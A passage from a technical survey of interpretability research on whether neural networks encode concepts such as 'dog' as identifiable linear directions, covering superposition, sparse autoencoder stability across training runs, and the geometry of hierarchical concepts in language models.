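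This freedom also affects the two ways of finding a concept vector from labelled photographs. Multiplying a network's representations by $A$ also multiplies the difference between the mean for dogs and the mean for everything else by $A$, but a probe's weight vector $w$ must be multiplied by $(A^{-1})^\top$ to give the same scores. In the two-neuron example with male and female animals, the angle between these vectors was 45°, but a suitable choice of $A$ can make it any angle from 0° up to, but not including, 90° without changing the network's output. The network's behaviour alone therefore can't determine which vector is the real direction for "male".

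Labels resolve some of this ambiguity. A least-squares probe with no penalty on the length of its weight vector $w$ gives every photograph the same score in both networks, provided there are enough examples to determine $w$. It therefore finds the same concept in each, by the comparison of scores suggested for the fourth test. A support vector machine may not, because it penalises the length of $w$, and $A$ changes lengths. A probe that is identifiable within one network can thus give different results in two networks that behave identically.

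### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

The theorem assumes that the scores are a linear function of the representation. For a middle layer $h$, the remaining layers compute a nonlinear function $g$, and the same argument shows only that $g(h(x))$ and its counterpart in a second network, $g'(h'(x))$, are related linearly. The middle layers could still be related by a nonlinear map that turns a direction in one network into a curve in the other.

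Yet much of the evidence for concept directions comes from the middle layers. In the Othello network, probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy about halfway through. The intervention on the sex of gorillas was in a middle layer. Lee and colleagues report that probes and interventions for sentiment in language models work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. Linear predictions of time and place also stop improving around the middle. The main theorems for language models apply only to the layer just before the output, and Lee and colleagues warn against using them to justify methods that work on earlier layers.

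Neural collapse could explain why concepts that cut across the labels fade towards the end of a network, at least in image classifiers, but not why they lie along straight lines before they fade. If all photographs of beagles end up at one point in the last layer, no probe on that layer can tell puppies from adults, or a beagle on grass from one on a sofa, although earlier layers still contain these differences.

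## Networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions

A layer with 2,048 neurons can have at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal directions. People can name far more visual concepts than that, and a language model presumably needs even more. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This could explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. It also makes concepts harder to identify, because overlapping directions are easy to confuse with mixtures of one another.

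### Five concepts in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed that even a tiny network can learn to use superposition. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number $x_i$ is the strength of one concept. A concept is absent ($x_i=0$) with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m<n$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

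$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of concept $i$. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ sets how much concept $i$ matters.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the result depends on $S$. If the concepts are usually present, the two most important ones get perpendicular directions and the other three get none. If they are usually absent, all five get directions, which form a regular pentagon when the concepts are equally rare and equally important. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the other pairs are 144° apart (cosine −0.81).

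The table gives the output for a pentagon of unit vectors with no bias, when every concept present has strength 1.

| Concepts present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only concept 1 is present, the ReLU removes the negative scores, and a small negative bias can reduce the two false scores of 0.31. When concepts 1 and 3 are present, the highest score goes to concept 2, which is absent. When all five are present, their directions cancel and $h$ is the same as for an empty input. The pentagon is therefore useful only if the concepts rarely occur together. About 2% of inputs contain more than one concept if each is present 5% of the time, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. The nonlinearity is also essential. Elhage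 and colleagues point out that a purely linear version never gains by storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

They also define how much of a dimension a concept has:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A concept whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has $D_i=1$. In the pentagon, every concept has $D_i=1/(1+2\cdot0.31^2+2\cdot0.81^2)=2/5$. A concept can thus have a direction of its own without having a whole dimension.

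In the toy model, superposition also reduces identifiability, the fourth test. Rotating $h$ changes nothing, as in any layer without a nonlinearity. But five concepts can also be placed around a pentagon in 12 different orders, all with the same loss if the concepts are independent and equally important. "Dog" might be next to "cat" in one run and next to "car" in another, so the angle between "dog" and "cat" is not identifiable even up to a rotation, and different concepts interfere with "dog" in each run.

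The directions also depend on how common the concepts are. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five concepts rarer, the directions of the other four moved towards its direction. When they made it rare enough, it lost its direction, and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions. They fitted these two-dimensional models several times and kept the best result, because training often ended in a worse arrangement. They caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

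### How much room there is

High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than the plane does. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is a sum of $d$ terms of size around $1/d$ with random signs, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions, that is $1/64\approx0.016$.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound on the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions, where each coordinate is $\pm1/\sqrt d$ at random. The probability that the cosine exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Adding this bound up over all pairs lets us calculate how many random directions fit into 4,096 dimensions with at least an even chance that no cosine exceeds $\mu$.

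| Largest cosine allowed | Number of random directions |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20,000 |
| 0.15 | 7 billion |
| 0.20 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

A network could use this room only if the rest of the network could still tell the concepts apart. Garg and colleagues write the representation as

$$h=\sum_i z_i\,a_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of the $m$ concepts are present at once. A linear probe $b_i$ then reads

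$$b_i\cdot h=z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

The last sum is interference from the other concepts. Suppose each $b_i$ equals $a_i$, these vectors have length 1, and all cosines between them are below $\varepsilon/k$. Then the interference is below $\varepsilon$ no matter which concepts are present. By the bound on random directions, on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough for this.

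Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of $a_i$ and $b_i$ does much better, because any choice needs at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to the linear probe doesn't change this lower bound. A nonlinear method that searches for the simplest combination of concepts behind $h$ needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. A network can therefore represent a concept linearly, by adding a fixed vector whenever the concept is present, and a linear probe may still be unable to read it accurately.

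The number of dimensions the random construction needs depends far more on how many concepts are present at once than on the total number of concepts. For a million concepts, an error below 0.5 and an even chance of success, it needs about 5,700 dimensions if five concepts are present at a time and about 91,000 if 20 are. With five present, a billion concepts would need only 8,400 dimensions.

These guarantees hold even for the worst combination of concepts. If the interference terms have random signs, 100 concepts of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically produce interference of only $\sqrt{100}/64\approx0.16$. A linear probe could therefore be right most of the time well beyond the guaranteed range, but fail on particular combinations.

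The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ can also be very different from each other. Garg and colleagues give the example

$$a_i=c_i+\lambda a^*,\qquad b_i=c_i+\lambda b^*,$$

where all the $c_i$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ are unit vectors and nearly perpendicular. With $\lambda=3$, the representation vectors of any two concepts have a cosine of about 0.9. The cosine between a concept's own $a_i$ and $b_i$ is only about 0.1. Yet $b_i\cdot a_j$ is close to 1 for $j=i$ and close to 0 otherwise, so every probe works. In such a network, "the direction for dog" could mean the vector that the network adds when there is a dog, or the nearly perpendicular vector that detects it. If both kinds of vector must have a length close to 1, they have to nearly coincide.

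### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose that someone already knew all the directions and put them, with length 1, in the columns $d_i$ of a matrix $D$, called a dictionary. To find out which concepts are present in a representation $h$, they would look for a list of strengths $z$ with $h=Dz$. Since $D$ has more columns than rows, there are infinitely many such lists, but at most one of them can be very sparse. Let $\mu$ be the size of the largest cosine between two columns. If a solution has fewer than

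$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big)$$

nonzero entries, no other solution is as sparse. For $\mu=0.05$ the limit is 10.5, so the guarantee covers up to ten concepts at a time.

To prove this, suppose that $z$ and $z'$ are two different solutions. Their difference $v$ satisfies $Dv=0$. Let $v_i$ be its largest entry in size, and $n$ the number of nonzero entries. The inner product of $Dv$ with $d_i$ gives

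$$v_i=-\sum_{j\ne i}v_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

and the right-hand side is at most $(n-1)\mu|v_i|$ in size, so $n\ge1+1/\mu$. But $v$ can't have more nonzero entries than $z$ and $z'$ together, so at least one of them has $\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$ or more.

Researchers usually work outside this range. Any 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.043 in absolute value, so the theorem guarantees a unique code only for up to 12 active directions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) learned dictionaries of this size with between 64 and 256 active directions. Codes with that many active directions may still be unique, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

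In a real network the dictionary is also unknown, and finding it requires further conditions. If dogs and fur always appeared together and with the same strengths, the data would contain only the sum of their two directions, and nobody could recover each direction from it. Theorems on dictionary learning show that if the codes are sparse enough and include enough different combinations, only one dictionary fits the data, up to the order and scale of its columns. However, these theorems concern an exact fit, which a training algorithm isn't guaranteed to find.

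### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary and the codes together, from the representations of a network that has already been trained. It computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, and its entries are called latents. Each latent has an encoder vector, which detects something in the representation, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. These correspond to $b_i$ and $a_i$ above. Training minimises

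$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i|z_i|.$$

The second term pushes most latents to zero. The decoder vectors have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents. Neither version uses labels. After training, researchers or a language model name a latent by examining the inputs that activate it.

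In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This is direct evidence that the latent's direction can affect the network's output, although the experiment used a strength that never occurs naturally.

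Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 latents from DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 model in the gorilla study. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and computes a representation for each one. For a typical ImageNet class, such as rabbits, two latents mattered most for classification. One was active on the rabbit, and the other was active on the rest of the image, but only if the image contained a rabbit. "Contains a rabbit" therefore had at least two directions, found in different parts of the image. Other latents responded to the outlines of objects, or to shadows and perspective lines that indicate depth. Hundreds responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur, and were active only on the extra "register" tokens, which don't belong to any patch.

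An SAE may add little for a concept that already has labels. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on an SAE's latents with ordinary probes on the representation, using more than 100 labelled data sets, and found that the SAE probes had no consistent advantage. Like the later layers of a network, an SAE can make information easier to read but can't add any.

### A "dog" latent that misses beagles

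A larger SAE may replace a general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, it could have a latent for every breed of dog but none for dogs in general. In a related problem, feature absorption, the general latent remains but stays inactive on some inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may stay inactive for "lion" because another latent is specific to that word.

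The penalty on the latents can cause such gaps. Suppose a network adds a unit vector $a_{\text{dog}}$ for every dog and, if the dog is a beagle, also adds a perpendicular unit vector $a_{\text{beagle}}$. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct every dog perfectly.

| Decoder vectors | Latents for another breed | Latents for a beagle | Penalty for a beagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $a_{\text{beagle}}$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
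| $a_{\text{dog}}$ and $(a_{\text{dog}}+a_{\text{beagle}})/\sqrt2$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

The loss is lower for the dictionary in the second row, whose "dog" latent is inactive for beagles. An encoder can easily do this by subtracting the beagle signal from the dog signal before the ReLU. The network in this example has a perfect direction for "dog", and a linear probe trained with labels would find it. The SAE has the correct decoder vector, but someone who relied on the latent to detect dogs would miss every beagle. The data never contain a beagle that isn't a dog, so one of the combinations that would separate the two directions is missing. The same is true of most categories that contain other categories.

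### The same data, a different random start

Paulo and Belrose tested whether two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights find the same directions. They trained both on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order, and gave each 32,768 latents. Since the order of the latents is arbitrary, they paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

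Only 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs of the small model, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The threshold, a cosine of 0.7, isn't especially strict because it allows an angle of about 45°, but random directions in a space this large would almost never be that close.

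Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Yet its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A good description of a latent is therefore not evidence that another run would find it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the space of representations in a useful way, but does not give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

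They attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which is not convex and has many local minima. A support vector machine avoids this problem because its loss is convex. It is also trained on examples labeled "dog", whereas an SAE has to find both the concepts and their directions.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, about 75% of them did. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table also includes other types of SAE, such as JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each latent.

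| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

These figures are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ, and a match here requires only the decoder vectors to agree. With more training, the share of unstable latents fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

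Both studies found that the older SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs. Other researchers have reported the opposite, and the disagreement may come partly from how each study counts latents that are never active.

In TopK SAEs, stability falls as more latents are active at once. The effect was strongest in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, who trained three SAEs at each setting on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia 70M. The share of latents found in all three runs was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Most latents in the 256 setting were rarely or never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. A sum of 256 directions in a 512-dimensional space is hardly sparse, so one wouldn't expect a unique decomposition.

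### Which latents come back

Lim and colleagues could predict fairly well from a single run which latents would reappear. For 64 active latents, a classifier that used six simple statistics had an AUROC of 0.87. The best single statistic, with an AUROC of 0.82, was crowding, a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. How often the latent was active had an AUROC of only 0.61.

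Latents in crowded regions were more stable across runs, contrary to what Lim and colleagues expected. This might be only because such a latent has more chances of landing near another latent in the other run. To check, Lim and colleagues compared the activity of matched latents on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matched latents seem to be the same. The researchers suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts for which every run needs several latents.

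Gerasimov and colleagues compared what stable and unstable latents respond to. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A latent for a broad concept is thus more likely to reappear than one for a fragment of a word, which gives slight support to the idea that a concept like "dog" has an identifiable dimension.

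Stable latents also affect the network's predictions more than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next word. Removing stable latents did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents are active about 2.4 times as often, but the larger number of unstable latents more than made up for that difference. This is evidence that the network uses the stable latents as a group, but the experiment didn't test any single concept.

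Two matched latents could also have different effects when deleted. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares these effects. In DINOv2, a larger share of matched pairs passes its output test in layer 11 than in layer 6. A high cosine between decoder vectors is therefore not enough to show that an edit will carry over from one SAE to another.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one run lie in much the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differ, so these latents aren't simply noise. They reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with eight directions active at a time. Eighty of the directions were spread over the whole space, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different starting weights recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a direction in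 the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

The theorem on sparse codes explains why the plane is difficult. Among 20 lines in a plane, at least two must be within 9° of each other, so $\mu$ is at least 0.988 and the guarantee covers only one active direction, but on average 1.6 of the eight active directions came from the plane.

In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively occupy 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Knowing that a concept lies somewhere in a space of about 450–500 dimensions doesn't help much in finding it.

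All these comparisons retrain the SAE, usually on the same data in the same order, and test whether it finds the same directions in the same language model. This leaves open whether a retrained language model would learn those directions. Lim and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on different language models have similar sets of latents, especially in the middle layers, but a given latent may still have no counterpart in the other set.

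### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An SAE may find a latent for a concept that the network did not learn in training. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got plausible descriptions for the latents. One likely reason is that even a random transformer assigns a different vector to each word. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is accurately described as "the word *often*" in a network that has learned nothing.

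Gerasimov and colleagues made the same comparison using stability instead of descriptions, training SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The descriptions could score highly for both networks, but the stable latents almost disappeared in the random one over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Measuring stability therefore reveals an effect of training that description scores don't. Training didn't necessarily create any particular stable latent, though, since a concept that is easy to read from the input could be stable for that reason alone.

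### Stability from a shared starting point

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a way to make the dictionaries more stable. In an archetypal SAE, each decoder vector must be a weighted average of fixed reference points, with positive weights that add up to 1. A clustering algorithm chooses these points from the network's representations. A relaxed version lets each vector move a limited distance from the average. The 32,000 latents from DINOv2 come from an SAE of this type.

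In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the reported stability comes from the initialization. Every run in the original experiments started with its decoder vectors at the same reference points, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When they gave the runs different random starts on a layer of Pythia 160M, archetypal SAEs agreed less across runs than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between a decoder vector and its nearest counterpart in another run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK SAEs.

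They also found that a high cosine between two dictionaries can partly reflect a shared offset. The average representation in a layer is often far from zero, so vectors close to the data all point in roughly the same direction. The reference points had an average cosine of 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in DINOv2. Subtracting the average representation reduced both figures to about zero.

A fixed starting point makes the result reproducible, which can be useful in practice. But the runs then agree because of the researcher's choice, much as choosing a kernel by hand fixes a feature space. Testing whether the data determine the dictionary requires different starting points.

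Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several ordinary SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the representations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the SAE's weights.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

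An SAE, which gives each latent a single direction, will also be unstable if the network represents a concept in more than one dimension. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle. An SAE with eight latents evenly spaced around the circle, one active at a time, can reconstruct every point with a squared error of at most 15%. Eight latents rotated by 20° would do just as well, so the data determine the plane that contains the circle but not the individual directions.

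The usual matching test could miss this. With eight latents per run, every latent is within 22.5° of one in the other run, so the cosine between them is at least 0.92. The test's threshold is 0.7, so it would count all eight as shared.

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) replaces single latents with blocks of, for example, 16 latents. The method keeps the few blocks with the largest overall activity and sets the rest to zero, but it does not require the latents inside a block to be sparse. A block can therefore represent a whole region of a subspace. In InceptionV1, where neurons and SAE latents each respond to a limited range of curve orientations, one block covered the full range.

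The 32,000 blocks measured in DINOv3 used between two and four dimensions on average, although each could have used 16. In a video of a wolf, for example, the position within a block changed smoothly from one part of the animal's body to another. An SAE would reduce each such region to a line or divide it among several latents.

If "dog" is represented in this way, the fourth test must allow for a different symmetry. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the block's overall activity nor the reconstruction, so another run could at best recover the same subspace. In artificial data built from known curved shapes, the blocks recovered the shapes much better than an SAE did. This is good evidence that the method works when the data have this structure, but it doesn't show that two runs on DINOv3 would find the same blocks.

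## Animal, mammal and dog in language models

A language model has a vector for the word "dog" by construction. Its final step treats every word in the vocabulary as a class, and the probability that word $y$ comes next after a text $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)\propto\exp(w_y\cdot h(x)),$$

where $h(x)$ is the last layer's representation of the text so far and $w_y$ is a learned vector for the word. A vector for one word isn't yet a direction for a concept, though. A direction for "animal" would have to work for "dog", "parrot" and "trout" alike, and a direction for "dog" would have to work for "poodle" too.

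### Three meanings of "linear"

Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, recalled that he soon stopped asking whether language models represent concepts linearly and started asking what the claim means. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings:

1. *Shared direction.* The difference $w_{\text{queen}}-w_{\text{king}}$ is parallel to $w_{\text{woman}}-w_{\text{man}}$ and to the difference for every other such pair.
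2. *Probe.* A linear classifier can predict from $h(x)$ whether the next word will be the female or the male one.
3. *Intervention.* Adding some vector to $h(x)$ makes the female word more likely and leaves other concepts, such as the language, alone.

The first meaning implies the second, because the formula for the probabilities gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=(w_{\text{queen}}-w_{\text{king}})\cdot h(x).$$

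If all the pairs differ along one direction, that direction is a probe for all of them. It may be a cleaner probe than one fitted to labelled texts. If French texts were mostly about men, a fitted probe could learn to use French as evidence for "male", an error that taking the difference between two words would avoid.

The third meaning can require a different vector. Suppose that four words have these vectors:

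| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (−2, −1) | queen (0, −1) |
| French | roi (0, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

Changing the sex adds $(2,0)$ and changing the language adds $(2,2)$. Adding $(1,0)$ to $h(x)$ raises the log-odds of both "queen" over "king" and "roi" over "king" by 2. Adding $(1,-1)$ also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The steering vector that changes only the sex is therefore 45° away from the direction that the word pairs share.

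### The causal inner product

The 45° angle has no deep meaning, because an invertible matrix can change the angles in the last layer without changing the model's output. Park and colleagues therefore look for what they call a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, are perpendicular.

To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

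$$\langle a,b\rangle=a^\top C^{-1}b,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For the four words,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions $(1,0)$ for sex and $(1,1)$ for language now have inner product 0. Multiplying $(1,0)$ by $C^{-1}$ gives $(1,-1)$, the correct steering vector. Multiplying every word vector by $C^{-1/2}$ and every $h(x)$ by $C^{1/2}$ has the same effect. This step, called whitening, gives the word vectors the same variance in every direction, and all three meanings then share one direction.

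In $d$ dimensions, requiring concepts to be perpendicular leaves $d$ numbers in the inner product undetermined, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them beyond simplicity. But their choice is useful because it makes the angles between concepts the same in any two models that have the same vocabulary, the same output, and enough words to determine their last layers. If a matrix $A$ turns every $w_y$ into $Aw_y$, the covariance becomes $ACA^\top$, and the two changes cancel in the formula. Their choice therefore reduces the freedom from any invertible map to a rotation, as a fixed kernel does.

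Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words, leaving out one pair, and checked whether the difference for that pair pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the real pairs aligned with the average much better than random pairs of words did. The direction from French to Spanish, which they had computed from word pairs alone, also separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, but the direction for sex didn't.

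They then steered the model on the text "Long live the". Before steering, the most likely next word was "king". At a strength of 0.2 it was "queen", and at 0.4 "king" was no longer among the top five. In a similar test, the odds of "queen" over "king" rose while those of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. In the last layer, the change in the log-odds of two words is exactly the strength times an inner product between the steering vector and the difference of the word vectors, so these experiments mostly show the measured angles in another form and are less independent evidence than they seem.

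### From animal to poodle

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so there are no word pairs to subtract. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, instead look for a vector that, when added to $h(x)$, makes animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds or cats over dogs. Adding $v$ changes the score of word $y$ by $v\cdot g_y$, where $g_y$ is the whitened word vector, so this change must be the same for every animal word. With a suitable choice of origin, it is zero for all other words. The paper sets the length of $v_{\text{animal}}$ equal to the shared value, which gives the concept a magnitude as well as a direction.

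The step from "animal" to "mammal" should change which animal the text is about, but not whether it is about an animal. Park and colleagues proved that, if such vectors exist,

$$(v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}})\cdot v_{\text{animal}}=0.$$

The steps from mammal to dog and from dog to poodle are also perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the vector for "poodle" is a sum of four perpendicular parts. If the parts were equally long, "dog" would have a cosine of 0.82 with "mammal" and 0.87 with "poodle". "Dog" would have a direction, but it would share two of its three parts with every other mammal. Park and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder could have trouble separating such concepts and might do better with the steps between them.

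To estimate the vectors, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. The words for "mammal" are all those below it in the hierarchy, plus their plurals and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. "Poodle" almost certainly has too few words to be included. The estimated direction for a concept is that of $S^{-1}m$, where $m$ is the average of the concept's whitened word vectors and $S$ is their covariance. This estimate favours directions in which the concept's words have a high average score and differ little from each other. Before inverting $S$, they pulled it towards a multiple of the identity matrix, because most concepts have far fewer words than the model has dimensions.

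Park and colleagues plotted the cosines between Gemma's concept vectors as heat maps, which clearly reproduced the WordNet hierarchy and showed that successive steps down it were close to perpendicular. When they fitted each vector to 80% of a concept's words, the other 20% scored about as predicted on average, while random words scored near zero.

### Dog, sandwich, Tuesday

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues object that such geometry is to be expected in high-dimensional spaces, whatever the concepts. They found the same orthogonality and simplices for nonsensical concepts made of random words, and for real concepts when they replaced Gemma's word vectors with random, untrained ones.

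Whitening is part of the reason, because it turns any triangle of words into an equilateral one. For example, if "dog" is at $(3,1)$, "wolf" at $(3,-1)$ and "teapot" at $(-6,0)$, dog and wolf are 37° apart. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 4.24 and the second by 0.82, which moves the words to $(0.71,1.22)$, $(0.71,-1.22)$ and $(-1.41,0)$. All three are then 120° apart, and wolf is no closer to dog than teapot is.

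Whitening makes the average squared inner product of two random word vectors equal to the average squared length of a word vector, which is 2,048 in Gemma. If the vectors have similar lengths, a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.02$. Whitening cannot erase all the differences between the words, because Gemma has 256,000 of them in 2,048 dimensions.

The overlap between the word lists does the rest. Suppose that the vocabulary tells us nothing about meaning, so that "dog", "cat", "parrot" and "trout" have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Averaging them gives

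$$v_{\text{animal}}=\big(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\big),\qquad v_{\text{mammal}}=\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0\big),$$

and the difference, $\big(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14\big)$, is exactly perpendicular to $v_{\text{animal}}$. The estimator that Park and colleagues used gives the same two vectors here. But the calculation would be no different if the four words were "dog", "sandwich", "Tuesday" and "running" and the subset were the first two. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.71 in both cases, so a heat map of random word vectors would show the hierarchy as well. It appears because every mammal word is also on the list of animal words.

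According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the criticism by comparing the real parent concept with a random one. Only the real one gave a cosine near zero. However, if $v_{\text{random}}$ is perpendicular to $v_{\text{mammal}}$ and equally long, the subtraction alone makes the cosine between $v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{random}}$ and $v_{\text{random}}$ equal to −0.71. Lee and colleagues therefore consider the contrast largely trivial. It does show that the vector for "mammal" contains the vector for "animal", but the shared words already guarantee that.

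The test on held-out words answers the objection better. In the example with perpendicular words, a vector fitted to "dog", "cat" and "parrot" gives "trout" a score of 0, the same as "teapot". In Gemma, the held-out words scored far above random ones, so animal words do have something in common. The test would be more convincing if it had held out whole branches of the hierarchy, because the lists include plurals and capitalised forms. A random split can put "dog" among the fitted words and "Dogs" among the held-out ones.

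### What word statistics explain

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoid the problem of shared words by giving each concept only one word, so that "animal" has the vector of the word "animal". They start from the finding that, in ordinary text, the closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they occur near each other compared with what their separate frequencies would predict. This excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps $s$ between the words in WordNet, and they fitted it with $1.967\,e^{-1.235s}$.

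Word2Vec approximately turns a table of such excesses into vectors whose inner products reproduce it. The eigenvectors of the table are then the directions of greatest variation. Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, and "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" at the bottom. The fitted formula gives these leading eigenvalues:

| What the eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue |
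|---|---|
| Nothing (all words have the same sign) | 3.47 |
| Animals from plants | 2.71 |
| Bird from fish | 1.80 |
| Flower from tree | 1.80 |

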